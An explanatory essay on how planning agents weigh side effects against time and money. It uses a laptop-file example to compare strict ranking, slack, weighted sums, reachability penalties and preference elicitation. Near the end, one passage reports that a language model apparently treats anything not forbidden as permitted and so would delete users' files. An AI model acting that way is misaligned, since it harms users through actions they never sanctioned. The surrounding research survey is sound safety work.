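Strict ranking can also express a preference that no single score can. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a condition called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular catastrophic outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. Suppose a designer scores the catastrophe at minus one billion and two safe options at 1 and 0. A gamble that offers the better option with a one-in-ten-billion chance of catastrophe then averages about 0.9, so it beats the safe option that scores 0. With a larger penalty, the same thing happens at a smaller chance of catastrophe. The agent needs two numbers, the probability of avoiding the catastrophe and the expected value if it is avoided. It must compare options on the first and use the second only to break ties.

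### Strict ranking and small risks

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows exactly what each action will do. In practice, even compressing a file carries a tiny risk of corrupting it. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that strict ranking has no satisfactory way to handle such risks.

If the agent must avoid any chance of losing a file, it can't compress files or move them to the cloud, and it may not even be allowed to leave the disk full. If it must only avoid certain loss, the rule will almost never apply. A threshold gives inconsistent answers, though it seems more sensible than either rule. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of loss, and each of two compression jobs carries an independent 0.6% risk. The agent can do either job but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 1.2%. If it judged each job separately and did one every day, it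 would never exceed the limit, yet it would have an 89% chance of losing something within a year.

Barrington proposes rounding the expected amount of harm and letting other considerations break ties. On the laptop, a 0.6% chance of losing 200 files is an expected loss of 1.2 files. Rounded to the nearest ten, that is zero, so the agent can choose based on time and money. The same chance of losing 100,000 files is an expected loss of 600, which does not round to zero. He suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, to stop it from splitting one large risk into many small ones. The rule is usable, but someone still has to choose the unit of rounding, and the agent can trade harm for convenience when the difference in harm is lost in rounding.

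Strict ranking can make an agent give up a lot of time or money for a tiny reduction in risk, even when the risks are known. If two plans carry risks of 0.0002% and 0.0001%, an agent that ranks safety first will choose the second even if it takes a month longer. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings suit only objectives that people can't trade against each other, and that such objectives may be less common in practice.

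### Putting the task first, with slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib found strict ranking too rigid for this reason. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, they added slack, which is how far a plan may fall short of the best possible result on a higher-ranked objective to do better on a lower-ranked one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues apply this to side effects and, unlike Weld and Etzioni, put the task above avoiding harm. Their rule, stated in terms of costs, is:

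minimise penalty(side effects, θ), using only plans with task cost ≤ lowest possible task cost + δ

The slack is δ. The user's tolerance, θ, affects the size of the penalty, and the agent learns the penalties from feedback such as corrections. In one example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly, and the shortest route dirties a rug. If going round the rug took ten times as long, the owner might prefer a dirty rug. The method is meant only for side effects that are unwelcome but not safety-critical.

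In the laptop example, with time valued at $10 an hour, the task costs $1 by deletion, $40 by cloud storage and $60 by compression. A slack of $39 above the cheapest plan therefore allows cloud storage, and a slack of $59 also allows compression. If two plans tie for the least harm, the agent picks the one with the lower task cost.

| Slack | Plans admitted | Ana gets | Carla gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
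| Less than $39 | delete | delete | delete | delete |
| $39 to $58 | delete, cloud | delete | cloud | cloud |
| $59 to $318 | delete, cloud, compress | delete | cloud | compress |

With a slack of $59, all three users get the plan that is best for them. With a slack of $38, the agent deletes Carla's files, although she would pay $500 to keep them. It would delete them even if they were worth $5 million to her, because the rule never compares the penalty with the slack.

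The agent can also spend too much. Suppose Ben would pay only $5 to keep his files off outside servers. With a slack of $59, the agent still chooses compression, which costs $20 more than the cloud. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognise this problem and describe a case where raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's best value reduces the penalty by only three units, which many users would consider a bad bargain.

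They give a procedure for finding the smallest slack that avoids side effects completely. The agent first finds the best plan for the task, then removes every action that has a harmful side effect and plans again. The difference in cost between the two plans is the slack it needs, which is nothing for Ana, $39 for Carla and $59 for Ben. If the agent finds no plan the second time, the procedure returns infinity and the user has to set a limit.

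In tests where the robot couldn't avoid dirtying the floor, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because that had usually been enough when the harm was avoidable. In the laptop example, where the cheapest plan costs $1, the slack would be only 15 cents, and the agent would delete everyone's files. Setting the slack as a percentage works only when avoiding the harm adds little to the cost of the cheapest plan.

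The main advantage of slack is that users don't have to put a price on harm. It may be easier to say "spend up to $60 to avoid side effects" than to say how much keeping a rug clean is worth. The agent can also guarantee that the task won't cost more than the limit, provided its model is right and it finds the best plan.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein show in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that when outcomes are uncertain, the best policy may choose at random, because the slack limits the average cost. Suppose the agent can only delete the files or move them to the cloud, and the slack is $20. If it chooses the cloud 51% of the time and deletes the files otherwise, its average cost stays within the limit. The rule ranks this above always deleting, but few people would want an agent to decide at random whether to delete their files.

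A common shortcut for computing these policies avoids the coin toss but can reject good plans. Wray and colleagues let each action add at most (1 − γ)δ to the cost, where δ is the total slack and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. With γ at 0.95, a total slack of $59 allows only $2.95 per action. Choosing compression over deletion adds $59 in one decision, so the agent would reject it even though the plan stays within the total. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the limit in practice. Miura and colleagues warn that policies found with this shortcut can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

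### Adding everything up

A weighted sum is the rule from the first laptop example, where the best plan was the one with the smallest loss. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the version that many researchers use for side effects:

score = reward for the task − λ × distance from the baseline

The weight λ sets how much task performance the agent will give up to change the world less. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach, converting effects on what other agents can do into costs so that a planner built to minimise cost will also minimise those effects.

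The theoretical case for using a single score is strong. Shakerinava and colleagues start from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about choices between gambles. Under the theorem, anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a single score. They can compare every pair of options, and their preferences don't run in circles. Mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third doesn't change which of the two they prefer. If they rank one option between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to them as the middle option. Treating the score as a sum of separate amounts for time, money and harm is a further assumption that the theorem doesn't prove.

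A sum also handles small risks easily. A 0.6% chance of losing files worth $500 adds $3 to a plan's loss, and two such risks add about $6. A risk doesn't have to cross a threshold to count, and the agent spends more to avoid a large harm than a small one.

But if the agent adds up the costs, enough hours can outweigh any harm that has a price. Suppose the cloud service is unavailable, the laptop can't take a new drive, and compression would take 60 hours instead of 6. For Carla, compression now costs $600 and deletion costs $501, so the agent deletes her files. It would switch to deletion at just over 50 hours. If the files were worth $5,000 to her, it would switch at about 500 hours, or three weeks.

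This could be what Carla wants. If she would give up the files for $500, then waiting 60 hours is a poor choice, because at $10 an hour the wait costs $600. But she said she would pay $500 to keep them, and someone who would pay that much might still refuse to sell at any price. The hourly figure may also be wrong. Carla might pay $10 to save an hour this afternoon but hardly notice if compression ran all weekend. The sum multiplies any error in that figure by 60.

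Slack doesn't solve this problem. Compression would now need a slack of $599, so an agent with a limit of $59 would also delete the files. A dont-disturb condition would protect them, at an extra cost of $99 by Carla's figures. But it would also protect them if compression took a year, in which case she might well prefer to lose them.

The weights are hard to choose, and sometimes no weights give the plan a user wants. Wray and colleagues prove that a policy chosen with slack may not be the best one under any weighted sum. For example, the plan in the first section that takes 6 units of time and costs 22 is not the best under any exchange rate. Yet a user who wants the cheapest plan within 2 units of the fastest, which takes 4, should get that plan. It is the right choice for someone with a firm deadline at 6, but not for someone who values every unit of time equally.

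Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a weighted sum adapted to their test problems. The weighted sum performed poorly when the agent had to learn the penalties, even with a learning method that worked well with slack. It did much better with a perfect model of the side effects, and sometimes came close to the best possible result. This suggests that the weighted sum was more sensitive than their method to errors in the penalties, at least in these tests.

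### Matching the rule to the harm

A strict condition suits severe harms that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copies of Carla's files, especially if the agent could badly misjudge how serious such harms are. It also suits promises and rules. For example, saving time or money doesn't entitle Ben to break his employer's ban on outside storage. But someone must be able to state the condition precisely and decide how much risk of breaking it is acceptable.

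Slack is better for mild harms, such as water on a wall or a bumpy ride, when people find them hard to price but can say how much delay or expense they would accept to avoid them. A weighted sum works best for harms that users already trade against time and money, and for small risks that would make a strict rule unworkable. It also suits Ben's $50 objection to outside servers if that objection is only a dislike.

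Users can differ on whether avoiding a particular harm is a requirement or a preference. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) separate hard constraints, which a robot must meet to succeed at its task, from soft ones, which a user would like it to meet but will give up if meeting them would mean sacrificing too much. They argue that a single score confuses the two. They also assume that the robot already knows the hard constraints, noting that designers often know them and that they are often fixed, while soft constraints vary between users and over time. This assumption works for goals such as picking up everything on the floor, but less well for harm. Losing the 200 files doesn't matter at all to Ana but could be unthinkable for Carla.

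The right rule can also change with the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a car that puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first on busy city streets, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. Wray and colleagues vary the slack as well as the order. If the driver of a partly self-driving car is tired, their planner gives priority to roads where the car can drive itself and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, it puts travel time first and may accept a slightly longer route with less manual driving.

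Mixtures of these rules are common because a single request often involves several kinds of harm, and because the rules make up for each other's weaknesses. A sum alone would allow any amount of harm for a large enough saving, so an agent can use conditions to set a limit, then use a sum to choose among the many plans that may remain. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another combination, in which an objective counts as satisfied once it reaches a set level, and the agent moves on to the next. For example, an agent could treat any plan with less than a 0.1% chance of losing files as safe enough, then choose on time and money, although it would still face Huemer's problem with repeated risks.

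On the laptop, a designer could forbid the agent from losing any file that has no copy and have it add up everything else. Carla would get cloud storage and Ben would get compression, as before. If compression took 60 hours and no other plan were safe, the agent would wait or ask Carla instead of deleting her files. Unless Ana could switch the condition off, she would pay $40 for cloud storage instead of $1 for deletion, even though she doesn't need the protection.

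Users may not know in advance which rule they want. Amorese and Lahijanian (2023), in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, describe a restaurant robot that can cook several dishes together to save time or serve customers in the order they arrived. Their planner can find the lowest-cost plan that departs from the user's preferences by no more than a set amount. It can also compute every trade-off where neither cost nor fit with preferences can improve without worsening the other, and let the user choose. Computing them all takes much more computation on large problems, but in the laptop example it would mean showing Ben only three plans.

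## Default trade-offs before the user has said anything

Every rule for weighing harm against time and money needs somebody to supply its inputs. A weighted sum needs a value of time and a price for each harm, slack needs a limit, and a strict condition needs a list of what it protects. The agent can show Ben three plans and let him pick if he is at the laptop, but it has to start from defaults if he has gone to bed or if the choice is one of hundreds it makes in a day.

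The agent can take its default trade-off between time and money from transport planning, where governments publish official values of time. No comparable values exist for lost files or exposed papers, so defaults for harm have to come from general principles, such as keeping options open or leaving other people able to do what they might want.

### The official price of an hour

Economists estimate the value of time partly from people's actual choices. When a toll road runs beside a free one, a driver who pays $4 to save 15 minutes seems to value an hour at $16 or more, and a driver who stays on the free road seems to value it at less. Economists also use questionnaires that ask people to choose between imaginary trips with different times and prices. They usually fit a statistical model to both kinds of data, in which each extra hour and each extra dollar makes people less likely to choose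 a trip. If an extra hour lowers that likelihood as much as an extra $16 does, the estimated value of an hour is $16.

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) describes the weaknesses of each method. Researchers who observe real choices may misjudge or mismeasure what else differed between the two roads. A questionnaire specifies those differences exactly, but people may be wrong about what they would do.

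The department reduces the research to a few percentages of income. It values an hour of local personal travel at half of hourly household income, which it calculates by dividing the median annual income by 2,080, the hours in a year of full-time work. Business travel counts at the full cost to the employer, because the time saved could go into paid work. Personal time counts for less, partly because most people have fixed hours and can't turn a shorter commute into extra pay. The US Department of Transportation (2024) published these figures, in 2023 dollars:

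| Type of travel | Basis | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Local, personal | 50% of household income | $19.40 |
| Over 50 miles, personal | 70% of household income | $27.10 |
| Walking, waiting or standing | 100% of household income | $38.80 |
| Business | 100% of wages and benefits | $33.50 |

The US Department of Transportation had valued an hour of a person's travel time at an average of $21.10 for local trips of all purposes. It updated its values in December 2025, and its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80, in 2024 dollars. In that document's example, trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, with an average of 1.52 people per car. Removing the delay would save time worth $403,155 a year.

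Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists $21.80 an hour as the federal value for personal travel, but that figure is probably the average for all travel purposes. Caltrans also lists $28.20 an hour for long-distance personal travel. If $28.20 is 70% of hourly income, half of hourly income is only about $20.

### What $21.80 an hour implies for the laptop

Suppose the agent knows what Ana, Carla and Ben would pay to avoid each side effect. It doesn't know that they value their time at $10 an hour, so it uses $21.80 an hour.

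| Plan | Time and money | Ana's loss | Carla's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | $2 | **$2** | $502 | $502 |
| B: compress | $131 | $131 | $131 | $131 |
| C: cloud storage | $52 | $52 | **$52** | **$102** |
| D: new drive | $603 | $603 | $603 | $603 |

Ana and Carla still get the right plan. Ben gets cloud storage, which by his own valuation costs him $90, compared with $60 for compression. Cloud storage would be better for him only if he valued an hour at more than $16, because the five hours it saves would then be worth more than the $30 fee plus his $50 objection to outside servers. For people like Carla, who want to keep the files and don't mind outside servers, cloud storage is better if they value an hour at more than $6, so using the average leads to the wrong plan only for those who value it at less.

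Ben's $10 is not unusual. Under the department's rule, it corresponds to a household income of $41,600 a year, about half the median implied by the current figures. Even for a median-income household, the official figures don't determine whether someone with Ben's objection should get compression or the cloud, because the department considers 35% to 60% of hourly income plausible for local personal travel. For that household, the range is about $14 to $24, which includes Ben's switching point of $16. Estimates from other countries vary even more. When the department converted commuters' values from seven European countries to 2008 dollars, they ranged from $6.77 in Sweden to $18.52 in Spain.

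The department warns against using its values to predict how many travellers will choose a particular route, because that depends on how values vary across the population. It still has a good reason to apply one figure to everyone, because valuing each person's time by their income would make roads used by rich people look like better investments. According to its 2024 guidance, national averages help with concerns of this kind. An agent spending Ben's own money doesn't have this reason to ignore what an hour is worth to him.

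Waiting for a laptop also differs from sitting in traffic. The official values reflect what travellers could otherwise do with the time, and how unpleasant the journey is. According to the 2016 guidance, business travellers who can work on the way may gain little from a faster trip. For the same reason, Ben may lose almost nothing if his files take six hours to compress while he sleeps. But if he can't save an urgent report until there is space on the disk, an hour might be worth far more than $21.80 to him. The official figure is therefore a much better default for an agent that plans car journeys than for one that tidies files.

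The department also valued preventing a possible injury at $118,000 and preventing a death at $13.2 million, in 2023 dollars. Most agents that work on laptops won't need these figures.

### Penalising lost options

An agent that doesn't know which changes a user would mind can treat every change as potentially unwanted. The usual method is to score plans with a weighted sum that includes a penalty for distance from a baseline, which requires a definition of distance.

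Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure it by the options that the agent has closed off. In the simplest version, the reachability of a situation is 1 if the agent could still bring it about and 0 if it couldn't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible situations:

penalty = average over s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current situation)

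A disk with two files and no copies has four possible states: both files present, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four, since it can delete files later. Once it has deleted the first file, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. If it deletes both, it can reach only the empty disk, so the penalty is 3/4.

Simpler measures penalise the agent for making the baseline unreachable. The first deletion then incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent has no reason to spare the second file. Relative reachability penalises further deletions too, but by rapidly shrinking amounts. If each file is either present or gone, deleting k files gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which exceeds 0.999 after ten. On Carla's laptop, deleting the other 190 would add less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the situations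 people value most and learning the weights from human feedback, but the agent can't do this until someone gives it feedback.

In the laptop example, compression, cloud storage and a new drive are all reversible, so this version of the penalty doesn't apply to them. Another version gives situations less weight the longer they take to reach, so compression gets a small penalty because unpacking takes time. If the weight on the penalty is $100 and the agent values an hour at $21.80, deletion costs about $102 and cloud storage $52, so the agent chooses cloud storage for all three users. That is right for Carla, but Ana pays for protection she doesn't need, and the agent misses Ben's objection unless its model records who has had access to the files, which nobody can undo. Even with a perfect model, some effects would escape the penalty, such as a bumpy car ride. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*,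 acknowledges that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options.

The same penalty counts against changes the user wants, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the reward for the task can outweigh the penalty. A modest penalty is enough to make a robot go round a vase, because walking into it saves only a little time, but the robot would still break the eggs to earn the whole reward for the omelette.

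This reply is sound for changes that the goal requires, as long as the weight is neither too high nor too low. Krakovna and colleagues found good weights for their experiments by trying eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and keeping whichever did best on a score that was hidden from the agent and represented the designer's true preferences. An agent that has heard nothing from its user has no such score. The reply also doesn't address welcome changes that the goal doesn't require. Deleting old installers that a user would be glad to lose incurs the same penalty as deleting photographs.

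The choice of baseline can also produce odd behaviour. In one of their simulated tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents that used relative reachability with the starting situation as the baseline took the dish off the belt, even though they got no reward for doing so. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start. When that outcome was the baseline, three of the four versions of relative reachability led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

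Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented both problems. The agent also has to simulate what happens next, or it would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash and spill its passenger's coffee, so this baseline wouldn't penalise the car for spilling the coffee while driving. All of these tests used small grid worlds. The exact calculation compares every pair of possible situations, which is impractical for anything much larger.

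### Leaving other people's goals within reach

Relative reachability protects what the agent itself could do later, which may differ from what people could do. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf. The robot can still get it down, but shorter people can't.

A plan has a goal side effect on someone if that person could have reached a certain goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. The designer lists goals that people might have and gives each a weight. The plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks, so lower is better.

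Suppose Carla shares the laptop with her husband, who is asleep and can't be asked. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the next thing anyone wants is for him to print photographs from the old files, and a 30% chance that it is for him to check a tax return stored there. If the goals are weighted by these probabilities, a plan's score is the chance that it will block whatever someone wants to do next. Deletion would score 0.9 because it would block both goals, and so would cloud storage if Carla alone had the password. Compression would score zero, because he could unpack the files.

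Klassen and colleagues find the plan with the lowest score by rewriting the problem for an ordinary planner that minimises cost. The planner first reaches the original goal and records the resulting situation. It must then take each goal on the list in turn, restoring the recorded situation before moving on to the next. For each goal, it either finds actions by which the other person could reach it, which add no cost, or marks the goal as blocked, which adds the goal's weight to the total cost. The lowest-cost solution therefore begins with the plan that blocks the least, and the agent carries out only that part.

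The agent's own actions have no cost in this version, so the planner would accept any number of extra steps to keep the tax return within reach. Klassen and colleagues leave action costs to future work. One way to include them would be to add a price for blocking the husband's next goal to Carla's loss. If that price were $100, a 90% chance of blocking him would raise her loss under cloud storage from $40 to $130, and compression, at $60, would become the best plan. Any price above about $22 would have the same result, but nobody has given the agent a price to use.

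Klassen and colleagues' main example is a robot truck that has to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right squares leaves only one goal blocked. The raccoon can then reach the fountain, though not by the route it had planned. The researchers count spoiled plans like the raccoon's as a separate, milder type of side effect.

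The tests covered 12 problems from four settings. Standard planning blocked at least one goal in five of them, although three of those five were the same problem, with irrelevant objects added in two of them. The method that protects goals blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the others. It was much slower, taking 38 seconds on the truck problem, where standard planning took half a second, and 97 seconds on its slowest problem.

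Klassen and colleagues also tried minimising the number of changes, but this was a poor substitute. In the truck problem, it reduced the number of side effects from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In a problem about painting floor tiles, it blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. These cases show that an agent can make fewer changes yet interfere more with other people, though Klassen and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on the problems chosen.

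The method protects only the goals on the list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent trying to preserve those could do more damage to goals that nobody thought to include. It also counts a goal as blocked only if the person can't reach it at all, so compression would still score zero if Carla's husband needed six hours to unpack the photographs. The method also assumes that other people act after the agent has finished, but in many homes they would be using the same things at the same time.

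### How much weight other people should get

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. When it finishes its task, the agent receives an extra reward based on how well others can be expected to do from then on. Leaving out a discount for delay, its total reward is:

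total reward = α₁ × the agent's own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of others

The coefficients α₁ and α₂ are called "caring coefficients". Unlike the planning method, this method can account for goals that become harder to reach, because extra steps reduce the others' reward.

In one kitchen simulation, cooking with peanuts contaminates the room, and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent that considered only its own reward left the mess. A second agent, which protected its own ability to cook there later, spent one step cleaning, but the kitchen was still unusable for the next cook. An agent that considered the next cook spent two steps disinfecting it. In another simulation, a tall agent that considered only its own future tasks put the salt on the top shelf, so the next cook, who was shorter, needed an extra step.

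Another simulation varied α₂. Two agents each had to make a box, one after the other, in a factory that had only one key. With α₂ at zero, the first agent left with the key and the second couldn't make its box. A small positive value was enough for the first agent to return the key, which reduced its own reward little or not at all. At high values, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, but it lost more reward from this extra work than the second agent gained, so their average reward fell. For a planning agent, the ratio of α₂ to α₁ sets how much other people's time counts relative to the user's, so at zero the agent would give no weight to Carla's husband's time.

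The designer also has to decide how to combine the interests of several people. In another test, six agents enter a room through different doors to play with the same doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. Three reasonable defaults lead to different choices. If the first agent maximises the average reward, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers only the agent who would do worst, it minimises the longest distance that anyone has to walk. If its extra reward falls when others become worse off but doesn't rise when they become better off, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would inconvenience one of the six.

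In these tests, the agent either knew exactly what the others wanted or had only a few possibilities to consider. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how an agent would get realistic estimates of other people's wishes.

### When one person sets up the system

The person who gives an agent instructions may not speak for everyone in the household, so the agent may still have to guess what the others want. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) studied smart homes through a Mechanical Turk survey and a series of one-hour interviews. They call the people who introduce new functions "pilot users" and the others in the household "passenger users". This division was common in homes with several users, and pilots often had more control over the devices.

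The interviews suggested that smart homes reflect the values of their pilots, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives. This suggests that an agent can't treat a passenger's silence as agreement, though it doesn't show how often a passenger would have chosen a different plan. Carla might have set up the laptop agent and truthfully told it that she doesn't mind cloud storage. Even if the agent had learned her preferences perfectly, it could lock her husband out of his photographs. Until he can tell the agent his own preferences, a default that keeps his likely goals achievable gives him some protection.

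### Defaults in language-model agents

Agents built on language models get their defaults from training and from rules in ordinary language, which seldom include a rate for trading one side effect against another. OpenAI's rules count both time and money as side effects, so the aim of keeping side effects small doesn't settle whether an agent should use six hours of Carla's time or $30 of her money. The rules rely on a shared understanding for such trade-offs, which doesn't exist until the user has said something.

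A model's actual defaults can also differ from the published ones. eWeek reported that GPT-5.6 treats anything not prohibited as permitted. In the formula for loss, this means giving zero weight to every harm the user hasn't mentioned, so the agent would delete the old files for all three users.

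## Learning a trade-off by asking users to compare plans

An agent can replace a default value of time with the user's own by asking the user questions. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, usually ask people to choose between concrete alternatives, then infer the trade-off from those choices. They usually avoid asking directly how much an hour is worth or how important time is compared with money.

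The essential question in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) is how much of one objective a person would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. Questions about importance leave out that amount. Suppose an agent can compress a user's files for free in six hours, or pay $30 for cloud storage and finish in one hour. The user says that time is twice as important as money. If that compares an hour with a dollar, an hour is worth $2, and compressing the files is better. If it compares the five hours saved with the $30 fee, five hours are worth $60, or $12 an hour, and the cloud is better. The user may not know which comparison they meant. Asking them to choose between the two plans is much less ambiguous.

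Even people who understand the question often answer it badly. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that make it harder to reach useful trade-offs.

The alternatives should also describe results rather than the means of achieving them. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that the common practice of asking which of two patients should get an organ first confuses means with ends, because the answer doesn't reveal what people want the whole system to achieve. They instead asked people to compare overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. For the same reason, an agent should ask users to compare hours and dollars, and choose the compression software itself.

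### Narrowing the range

Suppose a new user, Dan, has ruled out deletion and doesn't mind outside storage. He has to choose between compression, which takes six hours and is free, and cloud storage, which takes one hour and costs $30. The agent knows only that he values an hour at between $0 and $20.

When one plan is faster and the other cheaper, the break-even value of time is the faster plan's extra cost divided by the hours it saves. Here it is $6 an hour, as it was for Carla. If Dan chooses the cloud, he probably values his time at more than $6 an hour, and if he chooses compression, probably less. The agent picks a pair of plans whose break-even value lies inside the current range, asks Dan to choose, and drops the values that don't fit his answer. It repeats this until one plan is best for every remaining value. If Dan's answer is reliable, the agent needs to ask him only one question.

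An agent could estimate Dan's value of time more precisely by inventing pairs of plans for him to compare. Asking whether he would pay $50 to save five hours splits the range of possible values at $10 an hour, and five questions that each halve the range would narrow its width to less than $1 an hour.

With more attributes, the agent has to learn several trade-offs at once. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person's valuation is a weighted sum, and their program tracks every set of weights consistent with the answers so far. Each new question splits the remaining sets of weights down the middle. A second phase then eliminates candidates by a slower method that provably converges on the person's true weights. The procedure took about 40 questions per participant.

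The weighted sum is an assumption, but one that is hard to avoid. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's valuations can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for even two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. They also tested language models that predicted people's choices from those people's answers and written explanations, and none was more accurate than the weighted sum. Measured by the values they learned, current US policy for allocating hearts achieves 66% of the value possible with hindsight, and a policy designed around those values achieves 95%.

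*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) uses a simpler method that keeps a single guess at the weights instead of a range. The weights can start out equal. In each round, the program shows the user two solutions and adjusts the weights after the user chooses one. This needs little computation, but a single guess doesn't show which other weights are still possible, so the program runs for a set number of rounds.

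### Updating from an unreliable choice

People sometimes choose the plan that is worse for them, especially when two plans are nearly as good as each other. An agent can allow for this by treating each choice as evidence. Suppose it thinks Dan's value of time is either $4 or $12 an hour, with equal odds. A common assumption is that the chance of choosing a plan follows a logistic curve:

chance of choosing compression = 1 / (1 + e^(−(cloud's loss − compression's loss) / 10))

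The 10 is a scale in dollars that sets how reliably Dan chooses the plan that is better for him. If the plans are equally good for him, the chance that he chooses compression is 50%. A $10 advantage for compression raises it to 73%.

| Dan's value of an hour | Compression's loss | Cloud's loss | Chance he chooses compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $24 | $34 | 0.73 |
| $12 | $72 | $42 | 0.05 |

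If Dan chooses compression, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that his value of time is $4:

(0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.94

Dan's answer changes the plan from the cloud to compression. Before the question, the average estimate of his value of time was $8, which gave an expected loss of $38 for the cloud and $48 for compression. After his answer, the average is about $4.50, and the expected loss is $34 for the cloud and $27 for compression.

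Choosing the cloud would have been weaker evidence, raising the probability that the user values an hour at $12 to only 0.78. Someone who values an hour at $4 loses only $10 by choosing the cloud, so they make that mistake fairly often.

The scale matters as much as the answer. If the scale were $50 instead of $10, Dan's choice of compression would raise the probability of $4 only to 0.61. An agent that assumes people are more reliable than they are will become too confident after a few questions.

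### Choosing without probabilities

When the agent has no sensible odds to start from, it can use the minimax regret rule. A plan's regret is how much worse it is than the best plan under the user's true preferences, and the rule picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose again that Dan's value of time could be anything from $0 to $20 an hour.

| Plan | Loss at $0 an hour | Loss at $20 an hour | Largest regret |
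|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | $0 | $120 | $70 |
| Cloud storage | $30 | $50 | $30 |

In the worst case for the cloud, Dan's time is worth nothing to him and he pays $30 for no benefit. In the worst case for compression, an hour is worth $20 to him and he loses $100 of time to save $30. The rule therefore picks the cloud.

The rule requires no probabilities, but its result depends on the ends of the range. If the upper limit were $12, the two plans would tie, each with a largest regret of $30. With an upper limit below $12, the rule would pick compression. Someone has to set this limit, and an implausibly high one can determine which plan is chosen.

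The agent can also choose questions by how much they reduce the largest regret. If it asks Dan to choose between compression and the cloud and his answer is reliable, no regret is left whichever he picks. If it instead asks whether he would pay $50 to save five hours and he says no, he values his time at no more than $10 an hour. Compression is then the better choice, but it could still cost him $20 more than the cloud.

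A mistaken answer is more dangerous here than in the Bayesian method, because it can permanently remove the true value from the range. Zilberstein and colleagues guard against this by assuming that a person may choose the worse option if the difference is within a set margin. With a $10 margin, Dan's choice of compression would show only that his value of time is at most $8, instead of at most $6. Compression's largest regret would still be smaller, at $10 compared with $30 for the cloud.

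Some trade-offs don't need a rate. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) has a language model look for conditions that a user would relax in return for something else. Suppose Dan had asked for the job to take at most two hours. The agent could show him two six-hour plans, one free and one costing $10. If he accepts only the free one, the agent records an exception allowing up to six hours if the plan is free. The instructions forbid relaxing a limit beyond values the user has accepted, so the agent couldn't infer that a free eight-hour plan would also be fine.

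### Discarding plans before asking

An agent with hundreds of plans could waste many questions on trade-offs that don't affect the choice. Ha and Haddawy's system avoids this by discarding dominated plans before it asks anything. It then asks for the trade-off between two attributes and uses the answer to merge them into one. The laptop's "time and money" column is a merged attribute. Merging usually makes more plans dominated. The system discards those, then asks again if the user still finds the list too long.

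To decide which two attributes to ask about, the system ranks the remaining plans on each attribute and finds the pair of rankings that disagree most. It measures agreement with the rank correlation coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

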